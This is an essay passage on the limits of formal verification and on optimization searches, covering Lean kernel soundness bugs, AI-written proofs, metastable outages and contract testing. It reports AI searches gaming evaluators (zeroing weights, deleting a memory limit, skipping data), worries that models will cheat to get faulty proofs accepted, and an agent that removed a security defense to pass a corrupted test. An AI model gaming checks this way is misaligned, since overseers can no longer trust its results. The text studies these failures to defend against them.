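Antithesis has a commercial interest in finding that proofs aren't enough. But its logs show the servers diverging, and it explains the cause in enough detail for others to check.

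### A compression library that AI agents proved

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in the language of the proof checker Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Routines that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, but other proofs cover the compression format and its checksums, and Lean's developers report that the library passed zlib's test suite.

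*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it misbehaves. The blogger gave the job to an AI agent, first deleting the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't see that the code was proved and give up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the application code, but the agent reported two bugs elsewhere.

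One bug was in Lean's runtime. To create an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes of bookkeeping to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can store, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the runtime reserves far too little memory for the data. The same kind of overflow made the textbook binary search fail on large arrays. The Lean bug affected every version of Lean 4 released before it was found, so any Lean program that let outsiders choose the size of such an array was at risk.

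The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. Each archive lists the size of its contents, and the reader requested that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the archive. A tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The clean result for the application code is weaker evidence for the theorems than it may seem. The fuzzers mostly tested for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorems are about whether the code returns the right data. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even without proofs, and the unproved archive reader had no memory corruption of its own either.

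Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test compilers, is a better test because it also looks for wrong results. In 2011, its developers reported more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, which has a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code. *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* reports that these bugs were in CompCert's unproved front end, which reads the source program, and that the proved optimization passes had none. Compilers rearrange programs most aggressively during optimization, so the proof covered a part that was likely to have bugs.

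It isn't always as easy to see where a proof stops as it is in lean-zip, whose archive reader has no theorems. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported a mistake in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys, in the cryptographic library libcrux. The proof that the code matched the specification should have exposed the mistake, but a build setting made the verifier accept that part without proof, while the project's status page listed it as verified. The mistake had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024.

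### Errors in the proof checker

A *soundness bug* lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. Hillel Wayne's *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) mentioned such bugs only for completeness, because they were much rarer than every other cause of failure. Nine months later, Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in one week.

Lean depends on a small program called the kernel, which checks every finished proof. Users don't have to trust anything else to produce correct proofs, because the kernel should reject bad ones. Lean's release notes (2026) for July 22 describe a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't affect people who followed the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

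The second bug did affect them, as the release notes for July 28 (2026) acknowledge. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), attributes the bug to a missing check in the program, not to a flaw in Lean's logic.

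Users can run a second checker as a precaution, though it adds little protection against mistakes copied from the first. The main independently written checker, nanoda, also accepted Kumar's false proof, but only in a version that was a week out of date. That version had an unrelated bug, so the proof had to exploit a different bug in each checker. An AI system for security research at OpenAI later helped find more errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had adapted that part from the kernel.

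Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is skeptical of this precaution. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the kernel missed. He thinks the real problem is that Lean builds complicated features into its kernel, while systems such as HOL Light derive the same features from a few basic rules, so a mistake in those features can't produce a contradiction. The nanoda results, which de Moura published two days later, show that a second checker can catch kernel errors, though these errors were found by deliberately searching for flaws, not because someone had believed a false theorem.

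Another defense is to prove the checker itself correct. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that work on such a proof had already exposed one soundness bug. In October 2026, Lean began to ship with four additional checkers (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved under close human supervision that it can't accept a contradiction, provided the set theory used in the proof is consistent.

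This still leaves a trusted base, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the lean-zip fuzzing had found the overflow. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof that exploited a bug in Lean's compiler would probably fail in the Rust version, which uses a different compiler.

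A user can also choose to add the compiler to the trusted base. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which is faster than checking every step. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. This mismatch was enough to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, even though the kernel had no bug. Lean lists the reliance on compiled code among a theorem's axioms, so users can see it by reading the list. The developers have since fixed the function.

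### When a search writes the proof

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol bugs to redundancy. A proved component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. Two mistakes rarely match in this way by accident. They add that verifier bugs would matter more if the programmer were an adversary.

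A search rewarded for getting proofs accepted can have the same effect as deliberate deception. If it runs long enough, it finds even rare checker errors, just as it would find loopholes in a weak contract. If two checkers with unrelated bugs each accept 1 in 1,000 faulty proofs, a search that tries a million of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past both. The danger is greatest when the theorem is false, because there are no correct proofs to compete with the faulty ones and any accepted proof must exploit an error. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura (2026) warned that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut" and described the kernel's soundness as essential for AI safety.

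People are also less likely to notice a strange proof when nobody reads it. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, generated in 11 days.

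*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. They disagree about whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Lean's recommended checks and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement. Max expects this to happen because AI developers have strong reasons to train models on proofs, and such training repeatedly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks that exploits are brittle and that experts can examine a suspicious proof in enough different ways to expose an exploit quickly. He admits he has thought less about mistakes in the statement.

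Those mistakes may be harder to rule out, because no kernel can detect them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound checker would never accept a proof of it, so this mistake would come to light. But a statement that is too weak can still be proved, so the mistake can go unnoticed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

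In another case, an AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since the theorem would be false if its list left out a group. But a definition of "simple group" that accidentally excluded some awkward cases would have made the theorem easier to prove.

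### Two readings of the failures

*To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!* concludes from lean-zip and CompCert that "Verification works where it is applied." On this reading, the remedy for a failure is to extend the proofs to the part that failed. De Moura takes this approach to Lean's kernel and expects a proved checker to eliminate a class of programming mistakes.

Wayne calls wrong assumptions arguably the most important and most subtle source of bugs in proved code. An assumption can also become false after the proof is finished, for example when a supplier changes the format of its responses, so someone has to keep checking the assumptions for as long as the system runs. Lim makes a related point about designs under the heading "Specifications are not code".

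Fonseca and colleagues found that verification was effective against protocol bugs but that its assumptions need testing, which supports both readings. The disagreement is less about the evidence than about whether to judge the proved part or the whole system. A correct protocol is little help to a customer whose server has crashed, and 9 of the 11 bugs in the joining code made servers crash or hang.

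The first reading can also become true by definition, if every failure is taken to show that verification wasn't applied there. Verdi's proof covered the function that ran out of memory, but only the list it returned. The claim therefore has to be about properties rather than pieces of code. Bugs that violate a proved property should be rare. Csmith's results and the eight-month search support this claim. The Lean bugs are exceptions, because an unsound checker can accept a proof of a property that the code doesn't have.

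Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the specifications, the tools and the joining code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This suggests that testers could ignore tens of thousands of lines of proved code and concentrate on the few hundred around it. That approach is harder to rely on if a search produced the code. A search could be rewarded for exploiting gaps like the one the Verdi programmers left by accident when they misunderstood network reads, so the number of bugs in systems that people wrote may be a poor guide to how many a search would leave.

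## What happens when separately optimized parts share infrastructure?

A proof or a test suite usually covers one part at a time. In a data center, many parts share the same processors, memory, disks and network links, so a part that returns only correct results can still slow down or overload the others. Automatic searches have already selected some of the parts that run in data centers.

### What searches have changed so far

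In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team described AlphaEvolve as a core component of Google's infrastructure. Google's Spanner database writes new data to files that it later merges, and AlphaEvolve improved the rules for merging them. This cut the amount of data written to storage per byte requested by 20%. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to discard from a full cache, a job that had taken people months. It produced a chip circuit design that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, called counterintuitive, and Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. The team reported a separate result for each part but no measurement of several parts running together.

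Two studies from the University of California, Berkeley, give more detail about how such searches work. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's loop, on problems such as scheduling and load balancing. Later that year, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) compared three search programs on ten tasks with two language models, running everything three times with up to 100 rounds per run.

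The searches matched or beat the best human designs on most of the tasks, typically within a few hours and for less than $30. One task was to spread the sections of a large language model, known as experts, evenly across graphics processors. The best program balanced the load as well as an unpublished one from a leading AI company, and ran in 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5.

Cheng and colleagues warn that a solution is only as good as its evaluator. One candidate achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In another task, a candidate deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and kept running without a limit. A third cut the cost of a data transfer by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The researchers recommend adding tests for such tricks and restricting which lines of code the search may edit.

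Those measures don't help with a part that works well alone but harms its neighbors. Most of the candidates ran in simulators, because a real system's code is often too long for a language model's input and takes much longer to run. When Cheng and colleagues timed the load balancer, they isolated each run from other programs. This made the comparison fair, but the timings came from a machine with no competing work.

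### Resources that contracts leave out

Two parts are coupled if the behavior of one changes the other's inputs or operating conditions. Contracts usually cover coupling through messages and variables, but rarely through processor time, cache space, network capacity or heat.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests, a service using the database can handle 3,000 per second. Suppose a search then tunes a second service that uses the same cache, and the score rises when that service keeps more of its own data there. If the cache then answers only 80% of the first service's requests, a load of 3,000 requests per second sends 600 to the database, twice what it can handle. The two services never exchange a message, and a contract about the correctness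 of their answers wouldn't mention the cache.

If each contract stated how much of the cache its service may use, a proof could add up the shares. But someone first has to realize that the resource matters. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes an incident in which the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to cool it down. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Each program's response was reasonable given what it could measure, but the programs affected each other through temperature, which designers rarely model.

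One of the Berkeley tasks shows how an evaluator can leave out this kind of coupling. Cloud companies sell spare capacity cheaply but can take it back at any time. The goal was a policy that uses this capacity as much as possible while finishing each job by its deadline. The best policy found saved an average of 6% more than the best published one. It tracks recent availability and returns to spare capacity once the supply looks stable.

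The simulator replayed recordings of past availability, so the policy could not use up the supply. That assumption is reasonable for one small customer. But if the policy succeeded and thousands of jobs used it, many would respond to the same history and return at about the same time. The supply might then run out, and the assumption behind the test results would be false.

### How retries multiply

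A call to another service sometimes fails temporarily, for example because a message was lost, so programs often retry. If each attempt independently fails 10% of the time, allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate from 90% to 99.9%. A search that scores a component on how many of its calls succeed would therefore favor retries.

Suppose a user's request passes through three layers of software before reaching a database, and each layer tries its call up to 3 times. If the database is failing, the top layer calls the middle layer 3 times, the middle layer calls the bottom layer 9 times, and the bottom layer calls the database 27 times, all for one request and with every layer keeping to its limit of 3. With five layers, the database would receive 243 calls, the figure given in the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*.

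The algebra of contracts could produce the number 27 if every layer's contract included its retry limit. The database's contract would also have to include the number of calls the database can handle. Without this information, each layer's limit looks harmless on its own.

The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This does little harm when failures are rare and random, but when overload causes the failures, each retry makes the next failure more likely, so the 99.9% calculation no longer applies. Amazon usually advises retrying at only one layer, which would reduce the 27 calls to 3. But if a search scores each layer separately, removing a layer's retries would not improve that layer's score.

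### Overload that outlasts its cause

A single layer of retries can also keep a service overloaded. Suppose a service can process 100 requests per second and normally receives 80, and clients try each request up to 3 times. A fault cuts the capacity to 50. A queue builds up until clients time out and start retrying. Once every request is tried 3 times, the service receives 240 attempts per second.

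When the fault ends, capacity returns to 100. The service still receives 240 attempts per second, so the queue stays long. If the service handles attempts in the order they arrived, it spends nearly all its time on attempts whose clients have stopped waiting. Those clients never get a useful answer, so they keep making 3 attempts per request and the load stays at 240.

The order of work matters here as well as the amount. Suppose the service instead rejected excess attempts immediately and at random, without using any capacity to do so. Then 100 of the 240 attempts would succeed, and fewer requests would need all three tries. If we treat each round of retries as one step, the load would fall to about 154, then 118, then 94, which is below capacity.

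Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern "metastable failure" in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A temporary disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that sustains itself after the disturbance ends. They found such failures much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, and considered systematic protection against unknown ones an open problem.

According to Huang and colleagues, a service always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest amplification, the greatest factor by which feedback can increase the load or reduce the capacity. With a capacity of 100 requests per second and threefold amplification, the limit is about 33. With 27-fold amplification, it is less than 4. At a load of 80, the service works normally but can fail to recover from a disturbance that is large enough and lasts long enough. Operators choose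 to run systems above the limit because doing so is much more efficient. A search that minimizes cost would make the same choice unless its tests included such a disturbance and checked that the service recovered.

Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often this happens. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including one at Twitter that they knew first-hand. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

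The survey can't show how common metastable failures are, because companies mostly publish reports about severe incidents. Some reports also lacked detail, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible. But the mechanisms they found go beyond retries. At Twitter, a longer queue took up more memory, so the service spent more time reclaiming unused memory. This slowed its work and made the queue even longer.

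Engineers may be able to predict metastable failures in a service they understand well. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulators and emulated services to estimate when a service is vulnerable.

### Recovery that depends on a neighbor's recovery

Farahbakhsh and colleagues express metastability in assume-guarantee terms. They measure how far each component is from a good state, for example by the amount of work in a server's queue beyond what the server can process in one step. A component is *stabilizing* if this distance eventually falls to zero and stays there as long as its environment behaves well.

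In the retry example, the server recovers if requests and retries together arrive more slowly than it can process them. The program that sends the retries recovers if it receives more acknowledgments than new requests. Once either has recovered, it provides the conditions the other needs. After a disturbance, however, neither has recovered, so the conditions each one assumes are not guaranteed.

These contracts have the same form as those of the two processes that copy each other's variables, so both components can wait forever. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the underlying faults "sins of composition".

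A metastable failure provably requires a cycle of components in which each can push the next away from its good state, or at least fail to bring it closer. An engineer can look for such a cycle by checking components in pairs. Without one, the system can't have a metastable failure, provided the measures of distance from the good states describe the components correctly. A system with such a cycle may still be safe, depending on the order in which things happen. In a simulated server that could process 35 requests per step and normally received 30, a short surge did no lasting harm, but a stronger one caused permanent overload. According to the analysis, the failure would disappear if the server answered original requests before retries.

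Another of their cases involved no message loss or queueing delays. A major gaming platform used a cluster manager to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server regularly sent a short message to show it was running. If a server failed to send one, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle server to replace it.

After several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and missed their messages, so the manager put them to sleep. Servers went to sleep almost immediately but took much longer to wake. Meanwhile, even fewer servers were active, so they became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

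Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command. The delay has to be longer than the time to wake a server plus the time the manager waits for a missing message. They prove that the new manager recovers from any temporary set of crashes, assuming for simplicity that servers stop missing messages as soon as enough of them are active.

Developers can use the Anvil tool to build a cluster manager and prove that it eventually brings its system to the desired state. The proofs assume that other components stop disturbing the manager until it has finished. In the gaming incident, the overloaded servers kept disturbing it, so such a proof would not have covered this case.

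### What separate optimization costs when nothing fails

Parts that compete for a resource can also waste it even when nothing fails. The economist Arthur Pigou described a simple case in 1920. Drivers choose between two roads from one town to another. The first always takes one hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers and an hour with all of them.

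The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver who considers only their own trip takes it, and they all spend an hour on the road. If a planner sends a fraction x of them along the second road, the average time is (1 − x) × 1 + x × x, or 1 − x + x². This is lowest at x = 1/2, where half the drivers take an hour and half take 30 minutes. The average is then 3/4 of an hour, so when drivers choose separately, the average trip takes 4/3 as long as necessary.

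Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, studied the same problem in general networks. They proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio for any network that meets these conditions:

- The delay on each road is linear, meaning that it has the form ax + b, where x is the traffic and neither a nor b is negative.
- There are so many drivers that no single one affects the delays noticeably.
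- The amount of traffic is fixed, and every driver takes the fastest route available given what the others do.

The second condition may fail in a data center, where a few large services can account for most of the traffic. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that the worst ratio rises to 5/2 when each user sends one indivisible unit of traffic.

The first condition often fails too, because queues grow much faster than linearly as a server approaches capacity, so the 4/3 bound can't be relied on there. If Pigou's second road took x¹⁰ hours instead of x, drivers choosing their own routes would still average one hour, but the best division would average about 17 minutes. The ratio would be 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

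Improving one part can even make everyone slower. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network with two routes, each made of one road that always takes 1 hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Traffic divides evenly, so each trip takes 1/2 + 1, or 1.5 hours. If a new shortcut takes no time and lets drivers use both of the x-hour roads, every driver takes it. Each of those roads then takes 1 hour, and each trip takes 2 hours. No driver can save time by switching back, because the old routes now also take 2 hours.

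The loss comes from scoring each driver separately. When a search tunes each service on its own delay, with the others held fixed, sending traffic along the slower road doesn't improve that service's score. A search that scored a routing rule by everyone's average delay could find the half-and-half division.

### When a neighbor is tuned again

A component tuned to its neighbors' present behavior may stop working well when they change, even if every written contract still holds. For example, engineers often set timeouts from measurements of a neighbor's response times. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of calls stay within. It warns that when nearly all responses take about the same time, a slight slowdown can cause many timeouts.

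Suppose a storage service guarantees a response within 50 milliseconds and in practice takes 8 to 10. A search tunes one of its clients and sets the timeout to 12 milliseconds, because that recovers fastest from lost messages. Later, another search tunes the storage service to write less to disk. The version it selects groups requests before writing them and responds in 13 to 15 milliseconds, well within the guarantee. But every call from the client now times out, and the retries multiply the load on the storage service.

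Like the server with the two-slot buffer, the client always needed more than its contract stated. But here, testing the client with the real storage service would not have exposed the problem, because the service answered quickly enough then. The failure began with a change to another component, and that change passed its own tests.

The new cluster manager has a similar dependence. Suppose a server takes 60 seconds to wake and the manager waits 10 seconds for a missing message. A sleep delay of 75 seconds is then long enough. If someone tunes the waking procedure to save power and waking then takes 70 seconds, the delay would have to exceed 80 seconds. The oscillation could return even though nobody had changed the manager.

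Testing each new version with its current neighbors helps, but it can miss the combined effects of simultaneous changes. If two teams tune their components in the same week, each may test its new version only with the other's old one. Ten components that each have an old and a new version can run in 1,024 combinations, and testing each new version with the old versions of the other nine covers only ten.

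A proof avoids the problem for the properties it covers, because it relies on the neighbor's contract rather than its measured behavior. If a client timed out after 12 milliseconds, an attempt to prove that it works whenever answers arrive within 50 milliseconds would fail. But contracts often omit response times and loads.

In a related experiment from the Berkeley work, Cheng and colleagues tuned the policy for cheap cloud capacity on a single pattern of availability, and it did worse on workloads it had not been tuned for. Tuning it on more varied recordings reduced the loss. The experiment varied only the recorded conditions, so it did not test what happens when a second search alters a neighboring component.

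### The AWS outage of October 2025

On October 19 and 20, 2025, an outage in one AWS region lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes how several automated systems interacted to cause and prolong it.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. They find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. Two of the copies interfered with each other:

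1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its own. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted the first one's plan because it was so old. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

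The Enactors could not repair the result, so engineers had to do it by hand. The first Enactor relied on the statement that its plan was newer than the one in use, and an action by the second made that statement false. Owicki and Gries's method checks for this kind of interference.

Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., but EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover. One of its programs had to renew an agreement, called a lease, with each physical server. So many leases had expired that attempts to renew them timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This "congestive collapse", as AWS calls it, continued until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines. The program had renewed all the leases by 5:28 a.m. The overload had kept itself going after its original cause was gone, as in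 a metastable failure, though AWS doesn't use that term.

The recovery caused a third problem. New virtual machines entered service before their network settings had reached them, so they failed automatic health checks. The load balancer removed them, then restored them when a later check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded and slowed the health checking system, which triggered another safeguard that took working capacity out of service. The connection errors ended after engineers switched off that safeguard at 9:36 a.m.

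The outage is good evidence that automated parts can undermine each other even when each follows reasonable rules. But engineers designed these parts, so the outage can't show whether parts selected by a search would undermine each other more often.

### Evidence about search-selected parts

Neither Google's account nor the Berkeley studies describe a failure caused by an interaction between two parts chosen by search. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't occur, because Google's account is a list of successes and the Berkeley researchers evaluated their programs one task at a time. Huang and colleagues' survey appeared three years before AlphaEvolve, and it classified outages by what started and sustained them, not by how the parts were chosen.

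There are some reasons to expect few joint failures for now. Cheng and colleagues report that these searches work best on small, self-contained pieces of code, and that they could readily understand the solutions in all their case studies. An engineer who can read a scheduling rule may notice that it would overload a neighboring component. But when a search optimizes one self-contained piece at a time, its score usually omits the effects on neighboring components.

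A direct experiment could compare two parts tuned separately, the same two tuned together, and two that people designed. Each pair would run on shared machines through the same temporary fault, and the experiment would mainly measure whether the pair recovered after the fault ended.

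## What makes a contract hold up under search?

To help keep optimized parts from failing together, engineers can test a contract before the search begins, build it into the score the search optimizes, and check or restrain the selected part before other components rely on it. Most of these remedies cover only what somebody has thought to write down.

### Checking whether a contract rules anything out

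The checks that need the least computation analyze a contract without proving anything new. Vempaty and colleagues' test for a reference to a named specification takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues look for guarantees that omit the input or leave part of the output unconstrained. Their example is a sorting method that guarantees only that its output is in ascending order. A method that always returns an empty list meets this contract, and the checker flags the contract because its guarantee omits the input.

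Goldweber and colleagues used the checker on six open-source verified systems and found five specification bugs. Two were in Amazon's encryption library, where the contracts for encrypting and decrypting allowed a routine to return a single zero byte whatever the input. The library's code appeared correct, but a search for faster encryption code under those contracts could have produced a routine that only returns the zero byte.

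Contradictory assumptions need a different check, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one for proof assistants. The check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the same proof. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The check was prompted by a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Two of its assumptions could not both be true, even though a translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful.

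These checks miss contracts that are merely too weak. Suppose a method is meant to find the largest element of a list. The contract "the result is at least the first element" mentions both input and output, but a method that always returns the first element satisfies it.

### Deliberately wrong programs

Mutation testing finds weaknesses in a contract by making small changes to a program that the verifier has accepted, such as deleting a statement or replacing < with ≤. If the verifier also accepts a changed program that behaves differently, the contract allows more than one behavior.

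*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a method that collects the elements two arrays have in common. Its contract guarantees that every element of the result is in both arrays, but not that every shared element is in the result. If someone deletes the code that adds elements, the method always returns an empty list and Dafny still accepts it. Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 Dafny programs. Some changes don't affect what a program does, so they had to check accepted changes by hand. In the 284 they checked, they found five weak contracts, about one for every 241 lines of code they examined.

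*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) automated this step. Its tool runs the original and changed programs on the same inputs until it finds one where the outputs differ. One method in the data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its contract guarantees only that the result is at least 0. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462. A version that always returns 0 also passes verification. Anyone can check this by running Dafny.

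The tool can also prove that a method's contract allows only one output for each input. It calls the method twice with the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the contract to reason about the calls, so if the proof succeeds, the contract itself guarantees equal results.

Of 3,910 verified methods, 3,323 had contracts that allowed several outputs for some input, and the tool automatically found evidence of this for 3,055 of them (92%). People are less reliable at spotting such contracts. In a collection of 218 hand-labeled methods, 19 contracts labeled strong allowed several outputs.

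Many contracts allow several outputs on purpose, and a contract that allows only one can specify the wrong one. Mutation testing gives an engineer a list of the choices that a search would be free to make. Even a contract that allows only one output leaves time and memory unconstrained, as the slow but proved programs in *AxDafny* showed.

Developers have begun to build such tests into systems where language models write the specifications. *Containment Verification* (2026) accepts a specification only if the proof fails both when most of its content is removed and when a language model inserts a plausible error. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose wrong outputs and rewards a specification for rejecting them. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) adds a search for programs that satisfy the contract by calling the specification's own function, as Tan's farm program did. Mutation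 testing would not detect these programs, because they can satisfy even a strong contract.

### Unrealistic assumptions

A wrong program can expose a weak guarantee, but it is little help in judging whether the assumption fits the real environment. Goldweber and colleagues found a serious mismatch of this second kind in a proof of QBFT, a protocol that lets the computers in a blockchain agree even if some of them are malicious. The proof's assumptions about the environment included a model of what a malicious computer can do.

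They changed the specification instead of the program and checked whether the original proof still passed. The proof passed even with a model in which attackers did nothing or only trivial things, which suggested that the original model might restrict attackers too much. They then wrote small proofs about particular actions a real attacker could take, such as copying signatures from one message and forwarding them in another. The model forbade this for some kinds of message. When they allowed it, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a run that violated safety. Two other errors made the specification too weak, and the three had roughly canceled each other out.

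This kind of testing takes more work. The mutation runs for QBFT and a similar system took between 80 and 191 minutes each on a cluster of 21 servers, and writing a full set of small proofs for either system took up to several days. Of the 61 changes that survived across all the systems, 13 were false alarms. The testers also have to think of the attacker's action, since mutating a model without temperature would not have revealed that Thompson's circuit depended on temperature.

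### Tasks that no correct program can pass

Sometimes the verifier contradicts the task, so only a wrong program can get a full score. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove such a contradiction before a coding agent starts work. In one example, the task required an agent to keep a security defense, but a corrupted test required its removal, and the agent removed it.

Their system has three steps:

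1. One AI agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging them.
3. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether a program that follows the specification must fail a test.

Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated it on 349 real programming tasks whose tests they had altered to contradict the descriptions. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most proofs, and this table compares it with a judge that takes the majority of five opinions from the same model:

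| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict proved in Lean | 51.1% | none |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | none |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

The judge found slightly more conflicts, so SpecGuard's main advantages with this model are that it provides proofs and can leave a case undecided. Holding back the inconclusive tasks as well would stop about 92% of the altered tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. SpecGuard found nine of 22 naturally occurring conflicts in public projects and proved eight.

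A proof in Lean is reliable only if the two translations are accurate. In a manual audit of 60 proofs, 52 represented their tasks faithfully, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. The method also assumes that the task description is right. Because it looks for contradictions, it won't find a case missing from a test suite, since the omission contradicts nothing. Finding the missing case still requires something like mutation testing.

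### Penalties, constraints and the worst environment

To hold up under search, a contract has to affect the score. Suppose a server starts with 100 points, minus 10 for each buffer slot and 5 for each request it loses in testing. A four-slot server that loses no requests scores 60, while a two-slot server that loses two scores 70 and is selected. If the penalty were 20 points per lost request, the two-slot server would score only 40, but another server might save enough slots to outscore one that loses nothing. A hard constraint prevents this tradeoff by giving no score to any server that loses a request in testing.

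Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that a search may favor solutions that violate a constraint if their total score is higher despite the penalty. It recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, an instruction that solutions violating the constraint are invalid regardless of score. It also advises keeping the scoring code in a separate file hidden from the language model, confirming that nothing outside the editable blocks has changed, and running each program twice to see whether the outputs match. Finally, it recommends fixing random seeds and checking the winners on data the search hasn't used. Fresh data matter because a search can adapt to cases that stay the same in every round.

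If every candidate violates a hard constraint, they all receive the same score, so the score cannot guide the search. Starting from a slow program that meets the contract avoids this.

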